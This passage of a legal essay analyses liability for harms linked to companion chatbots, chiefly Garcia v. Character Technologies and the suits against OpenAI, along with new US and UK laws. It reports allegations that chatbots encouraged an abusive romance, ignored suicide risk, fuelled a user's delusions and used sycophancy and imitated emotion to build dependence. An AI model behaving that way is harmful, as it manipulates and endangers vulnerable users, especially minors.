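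Chatbot replies don't fit this scheme neatly. Users write the greetings on Character.AI, so the company could plausibly claim protection for a greeting that sets up an abusive romance. A reply the user has edited is also largely the user's text. But a model generates the other replies, and the company that trains and runs it looks at least partly responsible for developing them. Regenerating a reply doesn't change this, because the user picks a reply without writing any of it.

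In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) tried to pre-empt the defence by describing Character.AI as itself an information content provider and stating that the claims arise from the company's own activities.

Plaintiffs can also sue over a service's design instead of its content. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claim that its algorithms keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The same argument should be easier to make about a chatbot, because its maker also supplies most of the words, while TikTok's users make the videos.

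### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI relied on other defences when it asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, to dismiss Garcia's suit. It and its co-defendants, including Google, mainly argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write and that its app isn't a product. Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion in the court's *Order* (2025), issued on May 21. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about what happened to Sewell.

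#### Characters and self-descriptions

In its order, the court gives little weight to users' ability to create characters. Following Garcia's allegations, it states that these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, although the creator's text influences them. It also mentions the descriptions that users write of themselves, and says it is uncertain how much influence either kind of text has.

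Sewell used at least two such identities, Jaeden and Daenero, and the characters called him by those names. In one of the chats the order quotes, the Daenerys character asks him to stay faithful and ignore other women, though his message hadn't raised the subject. He had supplied the name and some of the romance himself. Conway did not try to separate his contributions from the character's, and did not need to do so to decide the motion.

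#### Speech

Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling to young men. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She also drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI.

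In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that this is plainly wrong because words strung together are speech by definition, and that the sensible question is whose speech they are. He notes that the company's argument about listeners let it avoid saying who creates the content, which kept other defences open.

*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that the model transmits those decisions. This strengthens the claim to free speech but weakens the defense that the user wrote the reply. If a chatbot's reply expresses the company's own ideas, the company will struggle to call the same reply somebody else's content under Section 230.

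US defendants may argue inconsistent points in the alternative, such as that the user wrote the words and that the words were the company's speech. Both can sometimes be true, of different lines in the same chat. A sentence that Sewell typed over the model's reply was his, while the reply that followed was the company's speech, if it was anyone's. A company has to make this defence line by line, not for a whole chat.

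#### Product and duty

Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, but some treat the software that delivers them as one. Conway followed that distinction, allowing Garcia to bring product claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not over ideas or expressions within it. Conway reasoned that the harmful chats "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

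Goldman calls this line "illusory", since nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. User-shaped replies illustrate the problem. Letting a 14-year-old rewrite a character's lines is a design choice, but any harm comes from the resulting text. A court would have to decide whether a lawsuit over the editing feature is about the feature itself or the text it produces.

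The defendants also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Florida law doesn't normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty anyway, beginning before anyone used the app, because on the facts alleged, releasing it to the public created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

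Most of Garcia's claims survived, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

#### Settlement

The case never reached trial, which was set for November 2026. On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also agreed to settle four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The filings didn't disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval, according to the Associated Press (2026). By July the company was describing a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" by the families, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported.

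The settlement left the May 2025 order as the main result. Other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. No jury weighed the company's claim that Sewell had made some replies more explicit, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### Misuse, alteration and shared fault

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. California plaintiffs can prove one by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Garcia alleges in her complaint that safer chatbots were feasible at little or no extra cost.

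Replays like those by Moore and colleagues can help show that a safer design was possible, but a defendant would insist on comparing only models that existed at the time of the harm. In a case from 2025, that would allow a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo but not with GPT-5.4.

#### Foreseeable misuse

A maker is generally responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee, such as someone standing on a chair. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse or modification defeats a claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should count as the sole cause of the harm.

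Under that test, a teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide is not extraordinary. Barron reports that suicide was a major worry at Google while Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were developing Meena, a forerunner of Character.AI's technology. A former employee said the chatbot could easily learn to respond properly to direct statements, but that suicidal people often speak indirectly. The engineer who wrote Google's safety memo on the problem later joined Character.AI. This makes it hard to call Sewell's talk of "coming home" an unforeseeable use, even though he chose the phrase.

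Some lawsuits concern adults. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. They can't argue that the company should have checked his age, so their case depends more on what the company could have foreseen about adults in crisis.

Companies have a stronger defense when they can define the risk narrowly. A woman who sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Much of the dispute over foreseeability is about whether the risk is one man's plan, which few companies could foresee, or violence by some of their millions of users, which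 all of them could.

#### Alteration

Florida's rule of strict product liability follows a 1965 summary of US law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The rule covers products that reach the user without substantial change after the maker sells them. If a factory removes the guard from a saw and a worker loses a finger, the saw's maker can blame the factory.

A user who edits a reply changes one message with a button that the company supplied, and the app still works as designed. This is closer to adjusting a saw's blade than to removing its guard. The company would have a stronger argument that the product had been altered if someone had retrained a model on their own computer or connected it to an outside program that strips out the company's instructions, because the company would then have lost control of the product.

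The user's edit still matters to causation, even when it isn't legally an alteration. A jury could reasonably refuse to blame Character.AI for an explicit sentence that Sewell wrote.

#### Shared fault

Courts in most US states divide damages according to each party's share of the fault. Suppose a jury values a loss at $1 million and finds the company 70% responsible and the user 30%. In California the family would receive $700,000 from the company, leaving aside special rules about who pays which damages. If the jury found the user 60% responsible, the family would receive $400,000 in California but nothing in a Florida negligence case, because since 2023 Florida has barred claims by anyone more than half to blame for their own harm.

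Evidence about user-written personas and regenerated replies could be worth a lot of money even if it never defeats a claim. But any percentages of fault that jurors assigned would look more precise than they are. If an escalation needed both the persona and the model, even replaying the conversation can't split it between them. Jurors would be judging how badly each party behaved, not measuring how much each contributed.

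Courts usually compare a child's conduct with what they would expect of others the same age, so a 14-year-old who writes a romance with a character is unlikely to be blamed as much as an adult would be. Terms of use also bind children only weakly. In her complaint, Garcia disaffirms, or cancels, any agreement that Sewell had accepted, as the law generally allows for contracts made by minors.

Sometimes the person harmed never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The mother can't share the blame for messages her son typed, though OpenAI can still argue that his crime caused her death.

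### What the courts have seen

When Conway ruled, she had Garcia's allegations and the chats quoted in them. Those chats came from Sewell's family, which had incomplete access to his account. The order quotes several exchanges but does not discuss edits or discarded replies.

The court and the parties in Raine have a fuller record than the public, because OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts under seal and limited what it quoted openly. OpenAI had itself complained of selective quotation, but it gave a fair reason for the seal, which was that the material was sensitive. In December 2025 it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

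OpenAI referred to "chat transcripts" in its statement without specifying whether these include discarded replies, saved memory or custom instructions. A transcript of the visible branch would show whether ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, but not whether Adam had regenerated any of the replies his parents quote.

Someone harmed by another person's chats depends even more on the company. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her obtained an order requiring OpenAI to keep his account locked. She couldn't have exported his chats, and he has little reason to help her.

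More evidence may come from the coordinated cases in California. On February 3, 2026, a judge granted a petition to handle 12 suits against OpenAI together and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine and a suit by Allan Brooks, whose conversation reporters continued with Claude and Gemini. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the lawyers who would lead the cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A ruling on OpenAI's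 misuse defence in Raine was still to come in early December.

### Laws that put duties on the service

Some newer laws don't depend on who wrote a reply. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available. Operators must have a procedure to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to prevent some kinds of sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law has no exception for user-created characters.

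New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces it. The law's definition of a companion includes remembering a user's preferences to personalise the conversation, so a chatbot that its user has shaped through saved memory is a typical case.

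In Britain too, a company can have legal duties over a chatbot's reply, even if the reply counts as the user's content. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, explained in November 2024 that when a site lets users make chatbots and share them with others, the text those chatbots generate is user-generated content. The site still has duties over that content under the Online Safety Act, and the main ones on illegal material and child protection took effect in 2025.

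Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so a company can, for example, blame the user.

State governments are also suing OpenAI under older consumer laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, and some complaints point out that users can easily get around its safeguards. A user's workaround supports OpenAI's defence in a case like Raine,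 but in the states' suits it is evidence that OpenAI oversold the safeguard. What a particular user wrote matters less in the states' suits, because the alleged deception is in what OpenAI told the public.

### Cause and duty of care

A teenager who regenerates a reply until a character turns romantic has helped cause that reply. But if the service had a duty to keep such replies from children, her persistence doesn't transfer that duty to her. Similarly, a bartender who sells whisky to a 15-year-old can't defend himself by proving that she asked for it. Her request helped cause the sale, but the rule exists to prevent such sales. The teenager's persistence may still reduce the damages in a state that divides them by fault.

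For an adult, the duty may be narrower and the same clicks may count for more. A company could be required to warn him and refer him to a crisis line, but not to refuse to write the violent story he requested. His persona would then help show that the company had met its duty, because the law would have left the choice to request the story to him.

Proving that a company failed in its duty doesn't show that its model began the escalation. If a service should have checked ages and didn't, a jury could rightly find against the company without deciding whether the character or the teenager first raised the subject of sex.
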